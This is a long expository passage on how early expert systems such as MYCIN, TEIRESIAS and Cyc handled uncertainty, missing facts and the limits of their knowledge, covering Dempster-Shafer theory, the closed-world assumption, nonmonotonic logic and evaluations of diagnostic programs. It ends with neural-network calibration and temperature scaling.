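An answer's belief is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total mass on sets that allow it. Peter has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while Mary has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the evidence leaves undecided.

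For the well-tested coin, heads and tails each have a mass of about 0.5, so belief and plausibility are both about 0.5. For the unexamined coin, all the mass is on "heads or tails", which gives heads a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Liu and Yager, in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, argue that a belief of 50% in heads is right only for someone who knows that the coin is fair.

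Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, work through a diagnosis of jaundice with four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" with strength 0.6. Another counts against hepatitis with strength 0.7, so it supports "one of the other three". In each case the remaining mass stays on the full list. Dempster's rule combines the findings by multiplying their masses and giving each product to the answers that the two sets share:

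| | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer (0.7) | Any of the four (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| Any of the four (0.4) | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.28 | Any of the four: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis now has a belief of 0.42, although neither finding singled it out. A mass of 0.28 stays on "one of these three", so nobody has to guess how to split it. Cancer has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.40, meaning that no evidence points to cancer in particular but the evidence has not ruled it out.

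A third finding then supports hepatitis with strength 0.8. This contradicts both "cirrhosis" and "one of the other three", so the products for impossible combinations add up to 0.56. Dempster's rule discards these products and divides the others by their total, 0.44. Hepatitis then has a belief of 0.55 and a plausibility of 0.68.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Dividing by what remains is risky when very little remains. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed this with an example in which two doctors examine a patient. According to *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, Doctor A assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumor, while Doctor B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumor.

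| | Concussion (0.99) | Tumor (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis (0.99) | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
| Tumor (0.01) | Contradiction: 0.0099 | Tumor: 0.0001 |

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and divides the last 0.0001 by itself. The tumor, which both doctors thought very unlikely, becomes certain.

One reply is that this result follows from the doctors' own numbers. Each rated the other's main diagnosis impossible by giving it a zero, and if both are right about that, only the tumor is left. Ordinary probability gives the same answer if the three diseases start out equally probable and the doctors' numbers serve as likelihoods. If each doctor moves one percentage point from their main diagnosis to the other doctor's, meningitis and concussion come out at almost 0.5 each and the tumor at about 0.005. The reply is correct, but it is not very reassuring to anyone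 building a program from experts' rough estimates, because experts often give a zero to a possibility they simply didn't think of.

Shafer's book offered a method called discounting for doubting the sources. Suppose we trust each doctor's report with a probability of 0.9 and put the remaining 0.1 on the full list of diagnoses. The combined result is about 0.47 for meningitis, 0.47 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumor, with 0.05 unassigned. This is much more sensible, but it depends on the value of 0.9, which someone has to choose.

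*Zadeh Example* recasts the problem as a small network and gets the same result as a different combining rule, which Philippe Smets proposed for cases where at least one of the two pieces of evidence is true. Smets's rule assigns each product to the set of all answers that either doctor allows. "Meningitis or concussion" gets 0.9801, and the belief in a tumor is 0.0001. The drawback is that two doctors who agree no longer strengthen each other's case.

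Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, points out that the discarding step assumes the evidence cannot really be contradictory. This is true in Shafer's own model case, a coded message from a consistent sender, because two decodings that contradict each other cannot both be right, but it isn't true of evidence from doctors, who can be wrong.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit to combine two equally reliable sources with Zadeh's numbers, and they report that its output invalidates Dempster's rule. The circuit is a case where the rule fails, but it doesn't show how a hospital should combine two opinions. A program could more practically guard against bad results by checking the discarded share before dividing. That share was 0.56 for the jaundice patient and 0.9999 for Zadeh's, and the program could stop at the second figure and flag the case for review.

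### Why MYCIN never used it

Jean Gordon was a mathematician who had come to Stanford as a medical student. Belief functions attracted her and Shortliffe most because they let evidence support a whole category of diseases. For example, a stain showing that an organism is gram-negative narrows the list of candidates without favoring any of them. Some of MYCIN's rules had instead supported individual gram-negative organisms with different certainty factors (CFs), which Gordon and Shortliffe admit were based more on guesswork than on solid data. Doctors often choose a drug knowing only the organism's family anyway.

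The theory also restored the distinction between conflicting evidence and no evidence, which van Melle's revision had lost. When the evidence for and against a hypothesis each has a strength of 0.9, Dempster's rule assigns a mass of 0.47 to each side and leaves only 0.05 unassigned. When there is no evidence, all the mass stays unassigned.

Converting MYCIN's rules looked easy because experts would not have to supply new numbers. A rule with a CF of 0.4 would put a mass of 0.4 on its conclusion and 0.6 on the full list. Two rules with CFs of 0.4 and 0.7 for the same organism combine to 0.82, as in MYCIN. Because the result is the same, Dempster's rule also double counts evidence from a single source, as MYCIN did.

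Shafer required the pieces of evidence to be entirely distinct, and critics complained that he gave no test for this beyond intuition. He replied that a Bayesian needs the same kind of judgment before applying Bayes' theorem. That is fair, but a belief network at least lets people record a dependence once they have noticed it.

The amount of computation was a more immediate obstacle, because MYCIN's 120 organisms form about 10³⁶ possible sets. Jeffrey Barnett, who gave the theory its name in one of the 1981 papers, had found a fast method for rules that each support or oppose a single organism. MYCIN's rules had this form, so Gordon and Shortliffe could have used it. But the method did not cover rules about families of organisms, which were the theory's main attraction, and including them would make the computation grow exponentially again.

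They published their proposal in 1984, six years after work on MYCIN's knowledge base had stopped, and had not implemented it. In 1985 they published an approximate method for families arranged in a tree, which, according to Liu and Yager, gave unsatisfactory results when the evidence conflicted strongly. Shafer saw from a preprint that no approximation was necessary, and he and Roger Logan published an exact method in 1987. The theory had become practical to compute, but by then there was no active MYCIN project to use it.

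Other programs used Dempster's rule. One, by John Lowrance, used it to combine analysts' arguments and eventually spread widely through US intelligence agencies. Liu and Yager also describe a character-recognition program by Galina Rogova that used the rule to pool the outputs of several neural networks. It made 15–30% fewer errors than the best single network, though this comparison doesn't show that Dempster's rule is better than a simpler way of pooling the outputs.

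### Intervals, reasons and vague words

Another approach is to keep every probability that is consistent with what the expert knows. If an expert can say only that between 20% and 40% of patients have tuberculous meningitis, a program can apply Bayes' theorem to both ends of that range. A positive result on the hospital's test, which has a likelihood ratio of 21, raises the range to between 84% and 93%. Peter Williams and later Peter Walley developed theories of this kind, which Shafer regards as different from his own.

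Sets of probabilities and belief functions differ in what they can represent. Pearl gives the example of three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, when all we know is that none has a probability above 1/2. A set of probabilities can represent this directly, but no belief function can. It would have to give each event a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2. For the first event, this requires putting half the mass on "the second or the third". The other two events require the same for their corresponding pairs, which brings the total mass to 3/2, when it must equal 1.

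An interval of 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance, is still 0 to 1 after a positive test, because Bayes' theorem cannot move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Intervals also make decisions harder. A program that should answer only above 0.75 needs another rule when its interval runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Saffiotti's *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, written in the late 1980s, described this as an open problem for belief functions too. Later proposals, such as one by Ronald Yager, ask the user to choose a level of pessimism.

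Paul Cohen proposed replacing the number with a record of the reasons for doubt, which he called endorsements. Saffiotti illustrates the idea with a meteorologist who reluctantly gives a forecasting rule 6 out of 10. The programmer suggests 8 because the rule warns of sudden frosts, which nobody should miss, and the meteorologist gives in. Separate endorsements would record that the rule rests on a correlation, that it is only a default assumption, and that its conclusion is dangerous. MYCIN's experts had made the same kind of adjustment for *Pseudomonas*, and it could not be seen in the certainty factor.

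The reasons behind a number can also show where it is unreliable. Saffiotti trusts a friend's word about 80% of the time, but the friend sells schoolbooks and lies about them. The 80% is misleading in a conversation about schoolbooks, and a program that has only the number cannot detect this.

Cohen's program, SOLOMON, could attach endorsements to rules, data and conclusions, but it combined them only by accumulating them. A conclusion might have three reasons for belief and four for doubt, and no one had a good general method for ranking it against another conclusion. Cohen later added rules for combining particular endorsements, and he and Michael Sullivan conceded that numerical strengths might help.

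Fuzzy logic deals with vagueness rather than ignorance. Doctors using MYCIN had to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and a doctor who knew the exact dose might still hesitate, because the word has no sharp boundary. Fuzzy logic expresses how well the dose fits the word as a degree, such as 0.7. No further fact about the patient would remove this vagueness, whereas the unexamined coin has a definite bias that nobody has measured. MYCIN's builders considered fuzzy logic but decided that it added unnecessary detail, since a doctor could already answer "Yes (0.7)".

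### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that probability can already distinguish the two coins if the program also treats the coin's bias, its long-run frequency of heads, as unknown. For the unexamined coin, the simplest choice is to consider every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is then:

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 0.5 both for the unexamined coin and for the coin that landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses (501/1,002). If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability rises to 11/12, or 0.92, for the unexamined coin but only to 511/1,012, or 0.505, for the tested one. The difference between ignorance and even odds therefore appears in how far new evidence would move the probability.

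The difference doesn't matter for a single bet on the next toss, because 0.5 is the right number for both coins. It does matter to someone deciding whether to collect more evidence. Seeing one practice toss of the unexamined coin raises the chance of calling the next toss correctly from 0.5 to 0.67. Seeing one of the tested coin raises it by about 0.0005.

On this test the Bayesian account does better than the simple belief function, which covers only heads and tails. The belief function's masses show that nobody has studied the second coin, but they don't determine how ten practice tosses should change beliefs about either coin. Saffiotti makes the general point that a probability's vagueness is distinct from its sensitivity to new evidence. To learn from tosses, a belief-function program must also include the coin's bias as a variable. Shafer acknowledged that many belief functions can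 represent the same statistical model.

The weak point is the starting distribution. Treating every bias as equally likely gives the unexamined coin a 1 in 11 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a fair coin. This is a definite prediction, even though the distribution is meant to represent knowing nothing about the coin. Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, objects that Bayesian analysis seems to treat such a spread-out distribution as strong prior evidence.

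For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 5,100 of 10,000 tosses. Before the tosses, we gave even odds that it was exactly fair and treated every bias as equally likely if it was not. A standard significance test rejects fairness at the 5% level, but the Bayesian calculation raises the probability of fairness from 0.5 to about 0.92, because we had spread most of the probability of an unfair coin over biases such as 0.2 or 0.9, which the tosses contradict. A Bayesian can choose a narrower distribution, but needs some knowledge of coins to do so.

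Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, argued that by adding variables in this way, probability could do anything the rival methods did, and do it better. Saffiotti replied that this might satisfy a philosopher but left a program's builder with many more numbers to find and much more to compute. *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems*, by van der Gaag (1989), makes a similar complaint about the rivals, most of which also required heavy computation. Many builders therefore stayed with simple schemes such as certainty factors.

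### Answers missing from the list

None of these methods represents a possibility that nobody has thought of. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a program that lists only tuberculous and bacterial meningitis represents complete ignorance by assigning a belief of 1 to the claim that the patient has one of the two, so fungal meningitis has a plausibility of zero.

The builder can add "something else" to the list of diseases. Belief functions have an advantage here, because the new entry can start with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, whereas a Bayesian must give it a prior and estimate how often unknown diseases cause each finding. But an ordinary rule that supports bacterial meningitis with strength 0.8 lowers the plausibility of "something else" to 0.2. The expert who wrote the rule was probably comparing bacterial meningitis with the other diseases on the list, not with diseases nobody had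 considered.

Smets proposed leaving out the division in Dempster's rule, so that the contradictory mass stays visible as a possible sign that the true answer is not on the list. For Zadeh's patient, that mass would be 0.9999, which might mean that the patient has a fourth disease, or only that one of the doctors is wrong.

The Bayesian's distribution over biases can fail without any such warning. Suppose the well-tested coin had alternated between heads and tails through all 1,000 tosses. Anyone who saw the sequence could predict the next toss. The formula uses only the number of heads, so it still gives heads a probability of 0.5. The distribution around 0.5 also becomes narrower with every pair of tosses.

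## Missing facts and questions outside the domain

Buchanan listed six things that the expert systems of his time did when a rule needed a fact they lacked: stop, ask the user, infer the fact from others, use a default value, guess, or continue without it.

### Carrying on without a fact

Suppose a patient at the invented hospital has had the spinal-fluid test, but the result is not back. The chance of tuberculous meningitis is 0.3, and the result will move it to 0.9 or 0.1. A program whose default is "negative", because three-quarters of patients test negative, will report 0.1. A program that guesses "positive" will report 0.9. A program that carries on without the result will report 0.3. This is the correct figure, because it is the average of the two possible answers, weighted by how often each result occurs:

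0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

A default does the most harm when the program stores it in the same form as a measured result. A doctor who reads 0.1 can't tell that the laboratory hasn't finished the test. Buchanan mentions that only some programs checked their defaults later.

Carrying on without the missing result gives the right probability only if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the disease. At another hospital, doctors might postpone the spinal tap for patients who are already unconscious, and 24 of the 40 patients without a result might turn out to be ill. The missing result is then itself evidence, and the probability that such a patient is ill is 0.6. A builder has to notice this pattern before accounting for it with an extra variable in a belief network or a MYCIN rule that has "not known" as a premise.

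MYCIN usually continued when a fact was missing, but when too many were missing, it warned the doctor that not enough was known about the case for a reliable conclusion. This was an early form of abstention, but it responded only to gaps in the description of the patient. A doctor could answer every question and still have a case that MYCIN's rules did not cover.

CONGEN, the same group's program for working out chemical structures, instead handled incomplete information by generating every structure consistent with the available facts. A chemist could see from the length of the list how much was still undetermined. This method suits chemistry because the rules of bonding determine which structures are possible, whereas medicine has no comparable rules for generating every illness a patient might have.

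Buchanan considered redundancy the basic protection against all these gaps. If a dozen findings support the same conclusion, losing two of them does little damage. But in a program that combines certainty factors, redundant findings also bring back the problem of double counting.

### When no entry means "no"

An airline timetable lists the flights that exist, so a traveler who finds no flight from Vancouver to Toulouse can reasonably conclude that none exists. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats as false whatever it cannot derive from its knowledge base.

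The assumption saves a lot of storage. Without it, an airline with 500 flights and 100 cities would need a separate statement for every flight and every ordered pair of cities, almost five million in all, nearly all of them negative. The assumption also lets a program answer ordinary questions. Reiter gives the example of a school database that records which of four teachers teach which of three students. If a user asks who does not teach a certain student, a program without the assumption returns no names, because the database contains only positive facts. With the assumption, it returns the two teachers who have no entry for that student.

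Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described how a program can draw negative conclusions as it reasons. The program tries to prove that a statement is true, and if every possible proof fails, it concludes that the statement is false. For the flight to Toulouse, the program finds no entry in the timetable and no rule that would imply one, so it answers "no".

Clark showed that any conclusion reached in this way also follows by ordinary logic from a "completed" database, in which the stated conditions for a fact are the only ones. Completing a database can reveal an assumption that nobody intended. For example, one of Reiter's sample rules is that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals. If this is the only rule about meals, the completed database implies that no other flight serves a meal.

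The same steps can kill a hospital patient. Suppose a rule recommends penicillin for an infection if the patient is not allergic to it, and the record has no entry under allergies. The program looks for proof that the patient is allergic, finds none, concludes that the patient is not, and recommends penicillin. An airline enters every flight because it wants to sell the seats, but an allergy gets into a record only if somebody asks about it and writes down the answer.

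Reiter stressed that the assumption requires complete knowledge of the subject. If we did not know whether one of the teachers taught a particular student, we could not use it for that database. He thought most applications met this condition, though that is more plausible for airlines and parts catalogs than for medicine. A builder can also restrict the assumption to records known to be complete. A hospital might treat a missing entry in its own pharmacy's log as proof that the pharmacy did not dispense the drug, without treating a missing allergy entry as proof that the patient has no allergy.

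Partial knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose the knowledge base contains the statement that a patient has either tuberculous or bacterial meningitis. The program can prove neither, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of "Horn" statements, a class that includes plain facts and rules with a single conclusion. But Horn statements exclude either-or statements like this one, so a Horn database cannot record that a patient has one of two diseases without recording which.

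Even when it produces no contradiction, the closed-world assumption removes "I don't know" from the possible answers. For any basic fact the database can express, the program can derive either the fact or its negation. This is convenient for someone booking a flight, but it hides the difference between a patient who has no allergies and one whom nobody has asked about them.

A system must also withdraw a conclusion drawn from a missing entry if the entry is added later. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already followed. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, gives an everyday example in *Common Sense Reasoning*, a section of a 1984 lecture. If you know that he has a car, you may decide to ask him for a ride. If you then learn that the car is being repaired,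 you drop the idea, and if you learn that it will be ready in half an hour, you decide to ask him after all.

McCarthy's own method, circumscription, assumes that a property holds for as few things as the known facts allow. A program can then assume that a bird flies unless its facts mark the bird as an exception, such as a penguin, and programmers can add exceptions later without rewriting the general rule. McCarthy compares this to a convention among people. If you hire someone to build a bird cage and it comes without a top, a judge will side with you. But if the cage has a top and you refuse to pay full price because your bird is a penguin and doesn't need one, the judge will side with the builder, because you had a duty to mention the penguin. That duty makes your silence informative. The blank under allergies would be informative for the same reason if the hospital's staff had a duty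 to ask every patient and did so.

### Stating that a fact is unknown

A knowledge base can avoid these mistakes if it has a way to express its own gaps. Levesque, in *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases*, argued that this requires a language that can refer both to the subject, such as the patient, and to the state of the knowledge base itself. If K means "it follows from the knowledge base that", the program can distinguish three situations:

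- K(allergic): the record shows an allergy
- K(not allergic): somebody asked, and the patient has no allergy
- neither of these: nobody has settled the question

A safer rule would recommend penicillin only in the second situation and tell the program to ask in the third. The position of K also matters, because a doctor may know that some organism has infected the spinal fluid without knowing which one. In Levesque's kind of language, K(some organism is the cause) is then true, but there is no organism for which K(this organism is the cause) is true. MYCIN could express something similar only through its crude test of whether any value had a certainty factor above 0.2.

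Moore (1983), in *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic*, developed a logic for an ideally rational agent who reasons about its own beliefs. He called it autoepistemic logic. The standard example is how a man knows that he has no older brother. Nobody needs to have told him so. He can reason as follows:

1. If I had an older brother, I would believe that I had one.
2. I do not believe that I have one.
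3. Therefore I have no older brother.

The conclusion depends on the first premise, which may be false for someone who grew up in an orphanage. The method is more selective than the closed-world assumption because a builder can add "if the patient were allergic, the record would show it" at a hospital that asks every patient about allergies, and leave it out elsewhere.

Some premises allow more than one reasonable set of beliefs. Suppose a program should assume that a patient has bacterial meningitis unless it believes the patient has the tuberculous form, and should assume the tuberculous form unless it believes the patient has the bacterial one. It can consistently believe either, and the logic gives no reason to prefer one. A doctor would want to see both possibilities, preferably with their probabilities.

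Ignorance is hard to derive from a list of what is known. If we are told only that a program knows the patient has one of two diseases, the program may also know which one. To conclude that it doesn't, we need to add that it knows nothing else. Levesque's later *All I know* introduced an operator meaning "this is all that is believed". Kurt Konolige's *Circumscriptive Ignorance* starts from a similar premise, that an agent has only limited information and methods available.

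These logics describe ideal reasoners, but a real program has to work out what it does not know. To do so, it must show that a statement does not follow from its knowledge base. In a language as expressive as first-order logic, no procedure can settle this in every case, and a search for a proof may go on forever. Builders therefore have to limit the language or stop the search early. If they stop it early, "I don't know" may mean only that the program ran out of time.

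### "I would have heard of it"

People draw conclusions from gaps in their knowledge without assuming they know everything. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) proposed the lack-of-knowledge inference, in which a person rejects a claim because they would remember it if it were true. For example, someone who knows South America well will deny that Uruguay is one of the world's largest oil producers, even if they have never read that it isn't.

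Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, restated the conditions for this inference in a form that a program might use. If the program knows a great deal about a subject but has no record of a fact about an important aspect of it, the fact is probably false.

We can put this in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose that 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin and that r is the probability that an allergic patient's record mentions the allergy. If nobody records an allergy that does not exist, a blank entry has a likelihood ratio of 1 − r:

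posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − r)

| Chance that a real allergy is on record (r) | Probability of allergy if the entry is blank |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0 | 10% |

The closed-world assumption sets r to 1 for every fact. At the other extreme, if staff never record allergies, a blank entry is no evidence either way and the patient's risk stays at 10%. Most medical records fall somewhere in between. A program that draws conclusions from missing entries therefore needs an estimate of how complete its information is, which is much harder to obtain than the information itself.

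### What TEIRESIAS could notice about its own rules

Davis had made one of the first attempts to give a program such an estimate. His program TEIRESIAS, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, helped doctors correct and extend MYCIN's rules. To demonstrate it, he deleted one rule from MYCIN and ran a case of blood infection. MYCIN wrongly listed *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause and missed two other organisms, *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus*.

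TEIRESIAS led the expert back through the reasoning to the source of the error. A rule had given *Pseudomonas* weak support (a certainty factor of 0.3), partly because the organism's category was "not known". The category was unknown only because Davis had deleted the rule that would have identified it. MYCIN had treated a gap in its knowledge base as a fact about the patient. When the expert added a rule that placed the organism among the Enterobacteriaceae, the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied, and another rule used the category to find the two missing organisms.

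A premise of "not known" is therefore riskier than it looks. The doctor who wrote the *Pseudomonas* rule may have had in mind a patient whose tests left the category open, but the rule also applied when the tests were informative and the knowledge base was incomplete.

TEIRESIAS could also compare a new rule with existing ones before adding it. For each topic, it kept a "rule model", a statistical summary of which facts the existing rules usually mentioned and which facts tended to appear together. In the demonstration, the new rule mentioned the type of infection and the site of the culture. TEIRESIAS printed a message that began "I hate to criticize, Dr. Davis" and noted that most such rules also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. Davis accepted the suggestion, and TEIRESIAS wrote the missing condition itself, using the gastrointestinal tract because that was the point of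 entry in this patient's case.

Davis and Buchanan (1977), in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, write that such methods aim to let a program "know what it knows". The demonstration supports a more modest description. The rule model behind the suggestion summarized only six rules, so "most" of them meant only a few. A new rule may look unusual because the expert forgot something, or because it is the first to cover a different kind of patient. Davis acknowledged that the method depended on the existing rules being correct and typical of those still to come. If they were not, he wrote, the system might continue stubbornly down the wrong path.

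TEIRESIAS came closest to recognizing its ignorance by ranking its topics from weakest to strongest, based on how many rules each had and how strong they were. An expert could ask which topics needed more rules, and the program would start with the weakest. In Davis's example, the program displayed that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus and prompted the expert for another.

Davis called this a first-order solution, because the number of rules on a topic does not show how many it needs, which may be three or four or more than a hundred. A program also cannot assume that every item needs at least one rule, since no rule could deduce a patient's name. Davis saw no easy way to work out what was missing from a knowledge base using only the information stored in it.

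TEIRESIAS also could not direct an expert to topics that were missing entirely from the knowledge base. It built a model only when a topic had at least two rules, so a disease with no rules never appeared on its list of weak topics.

TEIRESIAS could detect unfamiliar words. In an example that Davis and Buchanan adapted to investment advice, an expert enters a rule about the company Georgia Pacific, and TEIRESIAS reports that it cannot interpret the sentence because these words are unknown. The expert marks the new name with asterisks and confirms that it is a stock. TEIRESIAS then prompts the expert for where the stock trades and how risky it is. The program could extend its vocabulary this way because an expert was present to explain the new term. A doctor consulting MYCIN about a patient could not add terms like this.

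Buchanan knew this work well, and in 1981 he still listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among the characteristics of expert systems. He added that Socrates considered it a mark of wisdom to know when not to claim expertise.

### Two questions that MYCIN could not handle

McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually failed to recognize their own limitations. His main example was MYCIN, although he thought it did reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and understood what it could not do.

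In one of John McCarthy's examples, a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die from severe fluid loss long before the two weeks were over.

A certainty factor could not have revealed this mistake, because the identity of the organism was certain and the drug was effective against it. MYCIN chose drugs to match organisms and had no way to assess whether the patient would survive the treatment. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another section of the lecture, McCarthy explains that MYCIN did not predict a treatment's effects. It could not estimate when a patient might go home or what harm penicillin might do. The doctors who wrote its rules had considered such effects, but the rules contained only their conclusions. McCarthy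 also knew of no system that could conveniently represent two processes happening at once, such as an antibiotic killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

The other case concerns Legionnaires' disease. Scientists identified the bacterium responsible only after MYCIN was finished, so it was missing from the program's vocabulary. A doctor who typed in the name of any such missing bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". McCarthy presents this as stubbornness, but it was also MYCIN's most reliable refusal. The program accepted only single words and standard phrases, so it could not give advice about an organism it had no entry for. Free-text input later removed this barrier, and a language model will accept the name of any bacterium, real or invented, and questions that have no answer.

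MYCIN would have refused a misspelled name in the same way, so the refusal was not a judgment about medicine. It also helped only a doctor who already knew the diagnosis. A doctor treating one of the earliest patients would have had no name to enter, only familiar words such as fever and cough. MYCIN would have accepted these and compared the patient with the organisms on its list.

McCarthy's two cases therefore call for different remedies. Someone has to add a new bacterium to the list, and some of the specialists he consulted said that MYCIN would be fit for sale if it could be kept current. Updating the list would not have helped with cholera, because the organism was already on it. Other specialists told him that MYCIN was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations.

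### Leaving the boundary to the user

The usual defense of such programs was that a trained user would recognize their limits. A doctor treating cholera can see that the patient is losing fluid and will look elsewhere for advice on replacing it. In the discussion after McCarthy's lecture, an audience member argued that for the patient to be safe, at least two of the program, the doctor and the patient needed common sense. McCarthy replied that the doctor was supposed to supply it when using MYCIN, and that it was unclear whether the program needed it too. He also suspected that some warnings about MYCIN came from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

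The defense works for cholera because a doctor can see the danger at the bedside. It is weaker when a doctor consults a specialist program because the case is outside their own expertise, which is when they most need help. They may then be unable to tell whether the case is outside the program's expertise too. They can look up which diseases the program covers, but the documentation won't show whether this patient has one of them.

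A large test ten years after the lecture showed how much work the user had to do. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) evaluated the internal medicine programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients. The researchers entered each case using the program developer's vocabulary. Each program then produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and so did the experts.

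| Measure | Result across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Cases in which the program gave the correct diagnosis | 52% to 71% |
| Suggested diagnoses that the experts considered relevant, on average | 19% to 37% |
| Experts' original diagnoses that the program also suggested, on average | less than half |
| Relevant diagnoses that the experts had not thought of | about two per case |

The best result leaves about 30 of the 105 cases without the correct diagnosis, and the worst about 50. The programs produced ranked lists for these cases too, and a doctor would have had to notice that the correct diagnosis was missing.

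The experts also considered only two to four of every ten suggestions on the lists relevant. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* reports that when Berner and colleagues counted only the top five or ten suggestions, the share of relevant ones was still only about 25% to 35%, and the correct diagnosis appeared in only about 35% to 45% of cases.

The two extra diagnoses per case are the strongest evidence in the programs' favor. Even experts overlook possibilities, and a program with a long list can remind them of some. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were suitable for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest. This is reasonable for a reminder system, but it leaves out less experienced doctors, who might need the most help.

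The cases were deliberately hard, so the figures do not show how the programs would do with ordinary patients. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a later systematic review, pooled results from several studies and found rates of correct diagnosis between 62% for Iliad and 81% for Meditel, although the individual studies differed widely. A program may miss a diagnosis because it ranks the disease badly or because it has no entry for it. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reanalyzed the same 105 cases and scored separately whether each program's knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis. Making this distinction requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so a doctor with an undiagnosed patient could not do the same.

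### Cyc and the attempt to supply common sense

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first presented in 1987, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued for putting the missing common sense into the program instead of relying on the user for it. When specialists meet something unexpected, they fall back on more general knowledge or look for an analogy in a distant field, but an expert system can do neither. One of Lenat's examples was a medical program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty old car.

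The proposed solution was a very large knowledge base of facts too obvious to appear in textbooks or encyclopedias. If the medical program also had the facts that cars are not alive and that only living things catch diseases, it could reject the question about the car. It could also infer that a two-week treatment is no use to a patient who will die in two days.

Lenat had begun building such a knowledge base, called Cyc, in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His staff wrote the entries by hand in a formal language that could represent ignorance. A statement could be true, true by default, unknown, false by default or false. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that after about a decade of this work, Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading.

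The task was huge by the standards of expert systems. Buchanan had cited an estimate by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, allowing for the time its builders spent finding and correcting errors. At that rate, one team would need almost 10,000 years to enter a million rules. Cyc's staff worked much faster, partly because most everyday facts are simpler than medical rules. Cyc had about a million entries by the mid-1990s and more than 24 million by 2017, after well over 1,000 person-years of work.

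When the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited the Cyc project in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, he found that Cyc still lacked the knowledge for many of them. The planned shift to learning by reading did not happen on the scale that Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted, and people continued to write entries by hand. Cyc did find practical uses, such as at the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers search patient data. But it never became the common foundation that would let other expert systems recognize questions outside their field.

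More entries would have helped with the car and the cholera patient, where the necessary facts were common knowledge and someone only had to write them down. They would have helped less with the first Legionnaires' disease patients, because nobody yet knew the relevant fact. At most, Cyc's staff could have entered that medicine has not identified every bacterium. This would have let a diagnostic program keep "something else" on its list, but not calculate its probability.

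## How trained models produce confidence estimates, and how training distorts them

Cyc's staff typed in its facts by hand, and Pathfinder got its 14,000 probabilities from one pathologist. A neural network learns its probabilities from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, in small steps, so that it gives more probability to the right answers in a large set of examples. This removes the need for long interviews with experts. But no expert has judged the probabilities reasonable, so someone has to check their accuracy against outcomes.

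### Overconfident image classifiers

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the classifiers of its time were far more accurate than those of the 1990s but also far more overconfident. Part of the explanation is that a large network can learn to label nearly all its training images correctly. After that, it can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities of the correct labels toward 1, and it stays just as confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

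Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by a single number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, "cat" gets a probability of 0.94, and at T = 2 it gets 0.74. An engineer chooses the temperature that best fits a set of labeled images held back from training. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier is as accurate as before.

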